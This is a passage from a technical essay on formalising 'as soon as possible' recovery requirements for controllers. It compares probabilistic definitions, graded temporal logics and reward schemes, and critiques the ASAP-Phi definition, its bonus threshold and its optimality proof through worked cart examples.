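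A discount factor also makes an infinite total finite, and Teichteil-Königsbuch tested whether minimising discounted costs gives the same policies. It did on two problems from planning competitions, provided the discount factor was high enough, but there was no way to know in advance how high. In those problems all failed runs cost the same. He then built a grid world where each door could close permanently with probability 0.25, and where being trapped cost more in some places than in others. In this grid world, the discounted method chose a policy with a lower chance of reaching the goal, because the costs of trapped runs influenced its choice of route.

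### Ranking single traces

The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues uses none of these definitions. It calls a policy ASAP if, for any two traces σ and σ′ from the same starting state,

T(σ) < T(σ′) implies P(σ′) < P(σ).

A trace that satisfies the property earlier must be strictly more probable than any trace that satisfies it later or never.

As written, no policy can meet this condition if the cart starts outside its safe set, because the paper allows traces of any length. A successful run on the short route takes five steps, so its full trace has T = 5. Its first three steps also form a trace, which has T = ∞ because the cart isn't home yet. The condition requires the five-step trace to be more probable than the three-step trace. But the cart can't complete all five steps without first completing those three, so the five-step trace can be at most equally probable.

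Comparing only complete 30-step runs would avoid that problem, but the fastest policy could still fail the definition. Suppose p = 1 and we add a 20-step detour, so that the cart has three possible traces, with T = 5, 15 and 20. Always taking the short route gives them probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. This policy fails because the definition requires the 15-step trace to be strictly more probable than the 20-step one, and both have probability 0. A policy that takes the three routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time passes, even though it is slower on average. Any deterministic policy in a deterministic system fails in the same way if at least two unchosen traces have different satisfaction times, because all unchosen traces have probability 0.

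Replacing "strictly more probable" with "at least as probable" fixes this case but not the two-route example. With p = 0.9, a policy that always takes the short route arrives at step 5 with probability 0.9, never arrives at step 15, and gets stuck with probability 0.1. It fails the condition because arriving at step 15 would have to be at least as probable as getting stuck. Always taking the long route also fails, because the 5-step trace then has probability 0 and the 15-step trace has probability 1. A policy that takes the short route 70% of the time meets the condition, with probabilities of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07, but there is no obvious reason to prefer that policy.

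The problem is worse when states are continuous. The systems in the 2023 experiments, such as motors and bicycles, have real-valued states, and the main training algorithm, soft actor-critic, samples actions from a continuous distribution. Any exact sequence of states then has probability zero, so no policy qualifies under the strict inequality and every policy qualifies under the weaker one.

The underlying mistake is to compare traces one at a time. Suppose the cart can take any of ten lanes that reach home at step 5, each with probability 0.09, or a single path that reaches home at step 15, with probability 0.1. The cart is home by step 5 in 90% of runs, but the definition rejects the policy because each fast trace is less probable than the slow one.

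Just before their formula, Liu and colleagues say they want a higher probability of producing a trace that satisfies the property within a shorter time. Of the five definitions, the best chance by every deadline matches this aim. P(T ≤ n) is the total probability of all traces that arrive by step n, however many lanes they use. It also makes sense for continuous states, where a large set of traces can have positive probability even though each single trace has probability zero. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses dynamic programming in general state spaces to maximise the probability of one such set, the traces that reach a target before an unsafe region.

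With this repair, the cart has no ASAP policy when p is strictly between 0 and 1. That seems right, since "as soon as possible" doesn't determine whether the cart should risk the short route. The 2024 paper from the same group drops the ranking of traces. Its shortest-time definition is clear but covers only deterministic systems. Its problem statement allows for chance and maximises the probability of arriving by one fixed deadline, which is a different goal from arriving fastest.

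### Matching the definition to the harm

If the system is deterministic and harm only grows with time, the shortest trace is best, whatever the exact form of the harm. If the system is stochastic, the choice depends on how much harm a late or failed recovery causes.

Harm that builds up at a steady rate calls for the least expected time, provided every run ends. If a failed run does only a finite amount of harm, say L units at one unit per step, the short route is better when

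5p + L(1 − p) < 15.

For p = 0.9, this means L < 105. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate a finite penalty for failure with the example of a traveller who has a ticket for a concert in another city. The traveller may miss the connection on a cheap flight with a layover, but would almost certainly arrive on time by private jet. The cheap flight is still the sensible choice, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

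If the harm comes all at once at a known step, as with the dying battery, only the probability of being home by that step matters. The short route is better if that step is 12, and the long route is better if it is 20. If the step is unknown, a policy that is best for every deadline would be ideal. If there isn't one, somebody has to say how likely each deadline is. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 30. The short route meets 26 of those deadlines if it works, and the long route meets 16, so the short route is better when p is above 16/26, or about 0.62.

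The least time given success fits none of these harms because it leaves out failures. It is still worth reporting alongside the satisfaction probability, for example to a crew that wants to know when to expect the carts that do come back.

The safest-first rule suits cases where the harm is irreversible. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where reaching a dead end means dying. The rule puts no limit on the delay allowed for any gain in safety, so it ranks a 1,000-step route that works 99.1% of the time above a 5-step route that works 99.0%. That ranking is reasonable only if losing the cart is worse than any wait.

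Kolobov and colleagues also prove that, above some threshold, a finite penalty for dead ends gives exactly the same optimal policies as the safest-first rule. Below that threshold, actions with very different risks can have similar expected costs. In their example, one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3. A penalty of 500 was large enough on all 21 of their test problems, but they know of no principled way to choose the penalty beforehand.

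## Whether a formula can ask for speed

In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues say that STL and other formal languages "cannot express" common requirements such as "as soon as possible". They say the same of robustness scores, because these derive from the same formulas, and put the demand for speed into a reward instead. Their claim is right about formulas that are only true or false, but wrong about several logics that give each trace a grade. Computer scientists had designed one of these logics to express such requirements eight years earlier.

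### One trace at a time

A true-or-false LTL or STL formula cannot require a trace to be as fast as possible. Its truth depends on a single trace, but whether that trace is as fast as possible depends on what other traces the system could have produced. Suppose two carts take a long route through the same positions and return at step 15. The first cart could have taken a shorter route that always works, but a fallen shelf blocked that route for the second. Only the second cart returned as soon as possible. Their traces are identical, so any formula that is true of one is true of the other.

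This argument doesn't apply to a logic whose formulas compare several traces at once, but LTL and STL formulas don't do that. An engineer who already knows both systems can also get around it by writing F[0,5] safe for the first cart and F[0,15] safe for the second, but can't write one formula that works for both. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a task specification to a program and the system to its input, and they want the same program to work on every input. F[0,5] safe doesn't meet that standard, because somebody has to rewrite it whenever a fallen shelf changes how soon the cart can reach safety.

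### Putting a bound on the wait

Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, use the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. In STL this is

G (heavyBraking → F[0,10] airbag).

An airbag that opens after 1 ms is better than one that opens after 9.99 ms, but the formula is true of both. A tighter bound still doesn't distinguish between the airbags that meet it, and if no airbag can meet it, the formula is false of all of them.

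Using many bounds at once helps a little. Of the thirty formulas F[0,1] safe to F[0,30] safe, a cart that gets home at step 5 satisfies 26 and one that gets home at step 15 satisfies 16, so the count ranks the faster cart higher. But the count isn't a formula, and joining the thirty formulas with "and" or "or" gives one that is still only true or false. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, also object that bounds divide the future into finitely many zones, although there is no sharp boundary between "near" and "far". With these thirty bounds, arriving at step 31 scores the same as arriving at step one million.

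Parametric temporal logic replaces the number with a variable, as in F[0,x] safe. *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (2011), which draws on 2001 work by Alur, Etessami, La Torre and Peled, studies how to find the best values for such variables. For the cart, the smallest x that some policy can guarantee is 5 if the short route always works and 15 if the shelf blocks it, so the same formula works for both carts. However, the comparison between traces happens in the search for the smallest x, which is outside the formula. For any given x, the formula only states a bound. A guarantee also ignores how likely a failure is. If the short route works 99% of the time, the smallest guaranteed x is still 15, and if the long route can fail too, no x can be guaranteed.

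Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi took a different approach in *From Liveness to Promptness* (2009), using a "prompt eventually" operator, F_P. Under the definition in *Prompt Delay* (2016), F_P φ holds at a position, for a bound k, if φ holds there or at one of the next k positions. The formula doesn't specify k, and a system satisfies it if a single k works for all the system's traces and every prompt operator in the formula. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes the operator as the ordinary "eventually" with a bounded scope, and notes that the logic must exclude negation and implication for technical reasons.

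*Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that ordinary LTL cannot enforce any bound on a wait, so the new operator adds expressive power. Suppose a cart keeps slipping out of its safe set and takes 1 step to return the first time, 2 steps the second, 3 the third, and so on. G F safe is true because the cart always comes back, but G F_P safe is false because the waits eventually exceed any fixed k.

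But a k of one million is as acceptable as a k of 5, because the operator only rules out waits that grow without bound. It also requires a single k to cover every run, however unlikely. The cart on the ramp is certain to reach the top, but a run can contain any number of failed pushes, so no such k exists. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* addresses the same difficulty with parallel processes. If the scheduler can delay a process without limit, promptness is generally impossible, so the paper assumes a scheduler that can't. Finding the smallest k is again a separate computation, and *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) only approximates that k.

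### Giving earlier traces a higher grade

A graded logic assigns each trace a number, but the number need not depend on time. Liu and colleagues are right that the ordinary robustness score doesn't rank traces by time. For F[0,30] (d ≤ 2), the score is the largest margin by which the cart is inside the 2-metre radius at any step from 0 to 30. A cart that enters at step 3 and stops 1.9 metres from the centre scores 0.1, while one that stays outside until step 28 and then drives to 0.5 metres from the centre scores 1.5.

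Almagor and colleagues make time part of the grade. They take a discounting function η, which starts no higher than 1, strictly decreases with every step and tends to 0. Examples are 0.9ⁱ and 1/(i + 1), where i is the number of steps. The discounted "eventually" then has the value

F_η φ = the largest value, over all steps i, of η(i) × (value of φ at step i).

If "safe" is worth 1 when true and 0 when false, the largest term comes from the first step at which the cart is safe, so the value is η(T), where T is the satisfaction time. If η is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, getting home at step 5 is worth 0.59, getting home at step 15 is worth 0.21, and never getting home is worth 0. Because η never stops decreasing, an earlier arrival is always worth more than a later one, even at step one million.

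This formula still applies to one trace at a time, and the two carts on the long route both get 0.21. The comparison comes from maximising the value, which every reinforcement learner already does. The first cart can raise its value to 0.59 by taking the short route, but the second can't. The same formula therefore leads a learner to take the short route where it is open and the long route where it is blocked, so Liu and colleagues' claim does not hold for logics of this kind.

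Littman and colleagues get the same numbers from a random deadline. Their logic, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a constant probability of expiring at each step, and "eventually" succeeds only if the event happens before the operator expires. If the operator survives each step with probability 0.9, it is still active at step 5 with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The paper's symbol μ stands for the chance of survival in one example and the chance of expiry in the general construction, so readers need to check which one a number refers to. Alur and colleagues (2023) also object that the meaning of nested operators is unclear. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines it formally, making each operator's expiry depend on its own stream of independent coin tosses.

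Akazaki and Hasuo designed their "averaged eventually" operator for requirements they label "as soon as possible". The operator averages the score of F[0,τ] φ over all bounds τ up to the limit. For an airbag whose signal jumps from −1 to 1 when it opens after t ms, the formula with a limit of 10 ms has the value (10 − t)/10. That is 0.9 if the airbag opens after 1 ms and 0.001 if it opens after 9.99 ms. For the cart, averaging over the bounds 1 to 30 means dividing the earlier counts of satisfied formulas by thirty, which gives 26/30, or 0.87, on the short route and 16/30, or 0.53, on the long one.

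Choosing between averaging and discounting means choosing how likely each deadline is. Averaging is equivalent to a deadline that is equally likely to fall on any step up to the limit, and discounting at 0.9 is equivalent to one that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step.

If the basic facts in the formula are also graded by how well they hold, a policy that barely meets the goal early can still score lower than one that meets it by a wider margin later. The table compares the cart that stops just inside its safe set at step 3 with the one that drives deep inside at step 28.

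| Grade | Just inside at step 3 | Deep inside at step 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness score | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Averaged, using distances | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Averaged, "safe" worth 1 or 0 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Discounted at 0.9, "safe" worth 1 or 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Averaging the distances narrows the gap but leaves the late cart ahead. Discounting doesn't reliably fix this either. If "safe" is scored as the margin divided by the 2-metre radius, the early cart's discounted score is 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.036 and the late cart's is 0.052 × 0.75 = 0.039. To rank by time alone, the designer has to make "safe" a yes or no, as Akazaki and Hasuo do with the airbag.

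Akazaki and Hasuo compare their operator with Donzé and Maler's (2010) "time robustness", which measures the margin in time instead of distance. A car that has to reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds satisfies the requirement more robustly if it gets there early than if it barely makes the deadline. Donzé and Maler also combine the two margins by measuring, for each distance margin c, how long the signal keeps at least that margin. This gives a curve rather than a single number. Akazaki and Hasuo note that the area under the curve is a natural summary, and that their averages are roughly such areas.

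Akazaki and Hasuo keep separate positive and negative scores, because in a single average a long stretch far outside the target could cancel a success, or a large margin could hide a failure in another part of the formula. They prove that a positive averaged score implies a positive ordinary one, so replacing "eventually" with its averaged form never turns a failure into a success.

Their experiments used the operator to find faults in a simulated car transmission, not to train a controller. In one, the engine had to reach 2,000 rpm within 40 seconds, and a search program looked for throttle and brake inputs that would violate this requirement. The search succeeded in 32 of 100 attempts with the ordinary score and 81 of 100 with the averaged score. The averaged score may have helped because it falls as the engine takes longer to reach 2,000 rpm, which would guide the search towards a violation.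 Timing information can therefore help an optimiser, though here the optimiser was searching for delay.

### Turning a discounted formula into a reward

A learner needs rewards at each step rather than one score for an infinite trace. For ¬obstacle U safe, Littman and colleagues' method uses a small machine like the cart's automaton, which moves to "accept" when the cart gets home and to "reject" if it touches the obstacle first. At every other step, the operator may expire with some probability, and if it does, the machine moves to "reject". A single reward of 1 for reaching "accept" then makes the expected return equal to the probability of satisfying the formula.

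An example in the same paper shows why the machine's memory is essential. One action passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other avoids that state but has a 30% chance of getting trapped in a different bad state forever. The task is to reach the goal without touching any bad state, so only the second action can succeed. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, no size of penalty for being in a bad state makes the learner choose the second action, because a trapped run incurs the penalty at every step. A machine that records the first contact with a bad state can apply the penalty only once.

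Alur and colleagues handle nested discounted formulas with a reward machine, an automaton that pays a reward on each of its moves. For F_λ safe, where λ is the discount per step, the machine pays nothing until the cart is home and 1 − λ at every step from then on. With λ = 0.9 and an arrival at step 5, the discounted total is

0.1 × (0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + …) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

which is exactly the value of the formula. They prove that such a machine, with finitely many states, exists for every formula whose temporal operators all share one discount factor. For "or", the machine has to pay out the larger of two values without knowing which it will be. It tracks the difference between the two running totals and follows one side alone once the other can no longer catch up.

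If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues construct a system that spends a random number of steps in its first state, after which the controller chooses how long to stay in the second. The longer the system spent in the first state, the longer the best stay in the second, so the controller has to remember a number that can be arbitrarily large. When they wrote, nobody had an algorithm for computing an optimal policy with mixed discounts. Unlike with plain "eventually", a near-optimal policy can be learned from a bounded number of samples, but in their proof the learner remembers every label for log ε / log λ steps, where ε is the tolerance and λ the largest discount factor. For λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 44 steps. With two basic facts, "safe" and "obstacle", each step has four possible labels, so there are up to 4⁴⁴ histories, about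 3 × 10²⁶.

Sharing one discount factor has a drawback, because it applies to "always" as well. G_λ ¬obstacle has the value 1 − λᵐ if the cart first touches the obstacle at step m, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. Under the goal F_λ safe ∧ G_λ ¬obstacle with λ = 0.9, a cart that takes 15 steps to get home gets 0.21 for the first part. If it hits the obstacle at step 3, it gets 0.27 for the second part, so the whole formula still has the value 0.21, the same as without the collision. Writing the goal as ¬obstacle U_λ safe fixes this for the journey home, since any contact before arrival then makes the value 0. Almagor and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so a designer can discount the return and leave the obstacle rule absolute.

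Almagor and colleagues show that, even with that freedom, deciding whether a known system's value reaches a given threshold is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL, provided the discounting is exponential. A threshold also turns the grade back into a time bound. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, requiring F_η safe to have a value of at least 0.5 is the same as requiring F[0,6] safe. Adding an operator that averages the values of two formulas makes some problems undecidable, but *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) combines discounting and averaging and looks for near-optimal solutions.

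### A graded logic without a preference for speed

In recent work on graded rewards, the grade doesn't always depend on time. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces with values between 0 and 1. Its "eventually" takes the maximum value over the trace, so a cart that gets home at step 5 and one that gets home at step 15 both end with a value of 1. But the monitor gives the formula's current value as a reward at every step. If the episode runs through step 30 without discounting, the early cart receives a total of 26 and the late one 16. The incentive to be quick therefore comes from rewarding every step, not from the formula.

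Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded rewards with true-or-false and hand-written ones in twelve simulated environments. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed by the end of an episode. Average completion was higher with the graded rewards than with the true-or-false ones in eleven environments, in some cases by less than a percentage point. The largest gap was 94.8% against 4.8%, in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Hand-written rewards did best of the three in nine environments. These results are evidence that graded rewards are easier to learn from than true-or-false ones. They don't show whether graded rewards produce faster policies, because completion at the end of an episode doesn't measure how soon the agent got there.

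## How a satisfaction bonus creates time pressure

Liu and colleagues also reward the controller at every step. Their 2023 method, ASAP-Phi, pays the robustness score ρ while the specification φ does not hold, and a constant r_sat while it does:

r(t) = ρ(t) if φ does not hold at step t,

r(t) = r_sat if φ holds at step t.

The constant is a satisfaction bonus, and it must be much larger than any score. For the cart, let φ be "safe", which scores 2 − d when the cart is d metres from the centre of its safe set. The successful run in the first example scored −4, −3, −1, 0.5 and 1 at steps 2 to 6. With a bonus of 10, the cart instead receives −4, −3, −1, 10 and 10.

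The margin no longer affects the reward inside the safe set, so a cart that stops 1.9 metres from the centre gets as much reward as one that drives all the way there. The reward still includes the scores outside the safe set, and they determine how large the bonus has to be.

The bonus creates time pressure because the cart can collect it at every step. The cart misses out on r_sat for each step it spends outside, and it can't make up the loss later because the episode doesn't get any longer.

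### The training loop

ASAP-Phi trains with an actor-critic algorithm, which keeps two models. The critic estimates the discounted reward still to come from a state. The actor is the policy, and the algorithm shifts it towards actions that the critic rates higher. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw an episode length between a minimum and a maximum, and a starting state from anywhere in the state space.
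2. Compute the reward for the current step from the whole trace so far.
3. Sample an action from the policy, let the system move, and add the new state to the trace.
4. Pass the state, action, reward and next state to the actor-critic algorithm, which updates both models.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the episode ends, then start another, until the budget of training steps runs out.

The loop requires samples from the system but no equations, so the system stays a black box. Liu and colleagues also allow updating the models only at the end of each episode.

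The bonus creates time pressure through the critic, which estimates each state's value from the value of the state that follows. With a bonus of 10 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, and an infinite sum of future rewards, as in the paper's equations, a cart that stays inside has a value of 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. One step outside, the value is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 plus the score for that step, and two steps outside it is about 980 plus two scores. Each step of distance lowers the value by about one bonus, so the actor learns to choose actions that save steps.

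For tasks with an obstacle, Liu and colleagues also end the episode as soon as the cart touches it, so that a trace can't run through the obstacle and then collect the bonus. But they add no penalty for the collision, and the scores outside the safe set are negative, so ending the episode also ends the losses. Suppose a cart starts too far away to get home in time and has a score of −8 throughout. If it avoids the obstacle, it collects −8 at each of the 31 steps from 0 to 30, for a total of −248. If it hits the obstacle at step 3, it collects only −24. Training code often counts nothing after a failed episode, which makes the collision look better. Adding 8 to every reward would fix this, because stopping early could then never avoid a loss.

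### Three ways to pay for an arrival

Now suppose both of the cart's routes are certain to work and differ only in timing. The cart gets home at step 5 on one route and step 15 on the other, then stays there through step 30. The table leaves out the score and compares ASAP-Phi's bonus with two common alternatives, a single bonus on arrival and a penalty for every step until arrival.

| Payment | Discount factor | Home at step 5 | Home at step 15 | Gain from arriving early |
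| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 at every step inside | none | 260 | 160 | 100 |
| 10 at every step inside | 0.99 | 218.7 | 127.8 | 90.9 |
| 10 once, on arrival | none | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 once, on arrival | 0.99 | 9.51 | 8.60 | 0.91 |
| −1 at every step outside | none | −5 | −15 | 10 |
| −1 at every step outside | 0.99 | −4.90 | −13.99 | 9.09 |

Without discounting, a one-off bonus creates no pressure to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99, finishing sooner raises the return by 0.91, but this gain comes entirely from the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen only to keep the sums finite. Giving the same bonus at every step once the goal is met multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

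Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, so a learner that finds the exact optimum does equally well with a gain of 0.91 or 100. The size of the gain matters when another part of the reward favors a different policy, or when the learner's estimates are noisy.

A bonus of 10 for every step inside and a penalty of 10 for every step outside rank all policies the same way, because their totals over 31 steps always differ by exactly 310. The early arrival gets 260 with the bonus and −50 with the penalty, the late one gets 160 and −150, and a cart that never gets home gets 0 and −310.

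The per-step bonus and the step cost are equivalent only if the episode runs to its full length. If the episode ends when the cart gets home, the step cost still encourages speed, because it wouldn't have applied after arrival anyway. But the cart receives the bonus only once, so without discounting it gains nothing by arriving sooner. ASAP-Phi's loop continues after the cart arrives, and a designer who ended it there to save training time would lose most of the incentive to be quick.

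With discounting, a step cost also amounts to a one-off bonus. A cart that pays 1 per step until it arrives at step T collects

−(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) = γᵀ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ).

The first term on the right is a one-off bonus of 1/(1 − γ), and the second is the same for every run. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 on reaching the goal therefore lead to the same optimal policies, provided the penalty continues forever in a failed run.

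### Step costs and goal rewards in tests

Even when two rewards have the same optimum, a learner may find it much sooner with one than with the other. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that either penalizing each action or changing the learner's initial values is enough to make finding a goal tractable. Earlier work had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps.

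Their workshop paper *Exploration with and without a Map* describes the algorithm, a simple form of Q-learning. The learner keeps a number for each action in each state, starting at 0, and always takes the action with the highest number. It then replaces that action's number with the highest number in the next state minus 1. An action the cart has tried drops below 0, so the cart prefers untried actions, which lead it towards parts of the floor it hasn't visited. With n states, the cart needs at most on the order of n³ actions to reach the goal. No algorithm that starts without a map has a worst case of a lower order, although one that learns a map as it goes can be faster on some layouts.

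If the only reward is for reaching the goal, every value estimate stays at 0 until the first arrival, and the cart wanders at random. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) repeats the comparison on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. It measures the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A small gap makes the best action harder to identify from noisy estimates. The gap was 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1, 0.0485 with a step cost of 1, and 0.0509 with both. The learner was slowest with the goal reward alone.

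The equation above accounts for most of this. The gap with the step cost is about 20 times the gap with the goal reward, and 20 is 1/(1 − 0.95), so a goal reward of 20 would give the same gap as the step cost. Sowerby and colleagues kept all rewards between −1 and 1, which ruled that out. The remaining difference is in the starting values. A learner that has a step cost and starts with every state valued at 0 behaves exactly like one that has a goal reward of 20 and starts with every state valued at 20. This is why Koenig and Simmons could get the same improvement by changing either the reward or the starting values.

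Sowerby and colleagues also tested rewards given on the way to the goal, like the robustness score in ASAP-Phi. Rewards that rose towards the goal made learning faster. A constant reward at 19 intermediate points made learning slower than a reward only at the goal with a penalty for each step. The best dense reward they found was negative everywhere before the goal, so that stopping on the way could never be more attractive than reaching the goal. The cart's robustness score is also negative everywhere outside the safe set, but it rises steadily only if the cart can drive more or less straight to the safe set.

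A test closer to ASAP-Phi comes from Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated two-link arm had to move its fingertip quickly to a target and stay there. They trained it with soft actor-critic on three rewards:

- minus the distance to the target while outside, and 1 at every step inside;
- 0 outside and 1 at every step inside;
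- −1 at every step until the fingertip reached the target with almost no velocity, which ended the episode.

The first reward has the same form as ASAP-Phi's, with a bonus of 1. Policies learned fastest with this reward, and most slowly and erratically with the step cost. But across 30 trained policies per reward, the step-cost policies reached the target in about a third of the time on the easier version of the task and about half the time on the harder one. They also stayed in the target longer. On the harder version, they even collected more of the distance-based reward than the policies trained on it.

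The difference in speed is puzzling, because the second and third rewards are a per-step bonus and a step cost of the same size, which should favour the same arrival times. One likely cause is that the set-ups also differed. The step-cost policies had to arrive almost at rest, and their episodes ended on success, whereas the others ran for 1,000 steps. An arm that has learned to stop will also stay at the target longer. The test is good evidence that a step cost can train fast policies, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the set-up. On two real robot arms, the step-cost policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a reward based on camera images.

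Vasan and colleagues also found that learning from a step cost works in practice only if the untrained policy sometimes reaches the target by chance. They took about 10 hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. The time limit affects how often these hits occur. A Franka robot arm made about 13 hits when each attempt lasted at most 6 seconds, but about 8 when the limit was 30 seconds, probably because it spent more time stuck in unhelpful positions. In their setup, an episode continues after a time-out. The arm moves to a new starting position, and a reset penalty is added to its accumulated step costs. With a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds after 25 steps has a total reward of −385.

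A step penalty has to apply to waiting as well. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), an agent had to find a hidden path, and one version of the reward penalized it only for steps off the path. An agent can avoid falling off, so the penalty did not change the best policy. But success fell to zero for every type of network tested, because the agents learned to stay on known safe squares, where they received no penalty, until time ran out. Adding a bonus for visiting new states brought two of the networks back to their earlier success rates of 55 to 60%.

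ASAP-Phi gives every state outside the target a negative score, but some of these penalties can be small. If a shelf blocks the direct route to the safe set, the cart can park against the shelf, half a metre from the set, and lose 0.5 per step. The route around the shelf passes through positions with much larger penalties, so parking is the better choice until the cart has found the bonus.

All these results concern goals that the agent can still reach after a bad move. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) showed that when the agent can fall into a trap, a step cost is certain to favour a plan that reaches the goal, where one exists, only without discounting.

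### How large the bonus has to be

A quick path home can have worse scores than a slow one. Suppose the cart can swing wide around the shelf and arrive at step 5, with a score of −8 at each of the five steps from 0 to 4. Or it can squeeze past the near end and arrive at step 7, with a score of −1 at each of the seven steps from 0 to 6. (Both paths start at the same spot, so the first score should really be equal; holding it constant along each path keeps the sums short.)

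From step 7 onward both carts collect the same bonus b, so only steps 0 to 6 matter. The quick path collects −40 + 2b and the slow one −7. The quick path is better if

−40 + 2b > −7, so b > 16.5.

A cart trained with a bonus of 10 learns to take the slower path, even though 10 is larger than any score it can get outside its safe set. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus has to exceed 17.1 for the cart to learn the faster path, because the bonus comes later than the scores it has to outweigh and is discounted more.

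Liu and colleagues give a threshold meant to cover every case. If scores lie between ρ_min and ρ_max, and no trace is longer than k_max steps, they require

r_sat > ρ_max + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × k_max.

For scores from −8 to 0 and 30 steps, that is 240. This is much larger than 16.5 because it covers a case where the quicker path arrives only one step earlier and has the worst score for nearly the whole episode, while the slower path has the best score throughout.

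### The proof

The threshold is part of a theorem that any optimal policy under this reward is ASAP. The theorem uses the 2023 definition of ASAP, which requires earlier traces to be strictly more probable than later ones. When p = 1 and the cart could also take the 15-step route or a 20-step detour, always taking the short route fails this definition. That policy is still optimal if the bonus is large enough, so the theorem is false as stated.

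The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that an optimal policy is not ASAP. Then there are two traces from the same starting state, a fast one that arrives at step t₂ and a slow one that arrives at step t₃, and the slow one is more probable.
2. Extend the fast trace to step t₃ by keeping the system in the target. The extended trace is at most as probable as the original, so it is still less probable than the slow one. Call the two probabilities p_slow and p_fast.
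3. Let A be the discounted reward of the slow trace up to step t₃, and B that of the extended fast trace. The policy's value is p_slow × A + p_fast × B, plus C for all other traces up to step t₃ and D for everything afterwards.
4. Build a new policy that swaps the two probabilities and leaves everything else as it was. Its value is higher by (p_slow − p_fast) × (B − A).
5. If the bonus exceeds the threshold, B is larger than A. The new policy is then better than the optimal one, which is impossible.

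Step 1 covers only the case where the slow trace is strictly more probable, so it does not apply to the detour example. There, the 15-step and 20-step traces both have probability 0, so swapping their probabilities gains nothing.

Replacing "strictly more probable" with "at least as probable" in the definition would close that gap, but the swap in step 4 has a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues justify it by assuming that the system is a Markov decision process and concluding that the probability of each trace is independent of the others. Markov decision processes don't have that property, because the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the system's transitions, and the policy controls only its choices.

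Suppose the cart has only one available policy, and a faulty switch sends it home along a 5-step track one time in ten and a 15-step track the rest of the time. The policy is optimal because there is no alternative, yet its slow trace is nine times as probable as its fast one. This example involves no ties or unusual rewards, so the theorem is also false under the weaker definition.

Swapping can be impossible even when only the policy is random. Suppose the cart can turn left or right at each of two junctions, and both turns at the first lead to the second. To swap "left, left" with "left, right", the policy has to change how often it turns left at the second junction. That also changes the probabilities of "right, left" and "right, right", because the second junction is the same state whichever way the cart came.

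### The reward after arrival

Step 4 also requires that the swap not change D, the reward after step t₃. Liu and colleagues assume that once the system satisfies the specification, its expected future reward is a constant M, regardless of the policy and the trace so far. They argue that a recovery target is often a neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium, where the system settles by itself.

Taken literally, this assumption contradicts the reward, which is discounted from the start of the episode. With a bonus of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, a cart that stays inside forever has about 941 in discounted reward still to come if it arrives at step 5, and about 851 if it arrives at step 15. The proof only requires the two traces to have equal future rewards when compared at the same step, after both are inside.

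Even this can fail if the system has momentum. Suppose one cart enters at full speed at step 5, rolls out the other side at step 8 and returns to stay at step 20. Another enters slowly at step 7 and stays. By step 30 the first has been inside for 14 steps and the second for 24, so with a bonus of 10 and no scores they collect 140 and 240. A learner that maximises this reward picks the later arrival because it spends more time inside. The designer may well want that, but maximising time inside gives the earliest entry only if the cart can stay once it has arrived.

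### Discounting and the threshold

Step 5 contains an arithmetic slip. The threshold ignores discounting when it counts the possible loss from bad scores, which is up to k_max times the score range. That is on the safe side. But it also ignores discounting when it counts the bonus, which has shrunk by the time the cart gets it.

In the worst case on the paper's indexing, the two traces part after step 0, the fast one has the worst possible score and the slow one the best from step 1 to step 29, and the fast one then gains a single bonus at step 30. With scores from −8 to 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, the discounted loss comes to 200. A bonus of 240 at step 30 is worth 240 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 178, which doesn't cover it. The bonus has to exceed ρ_max by

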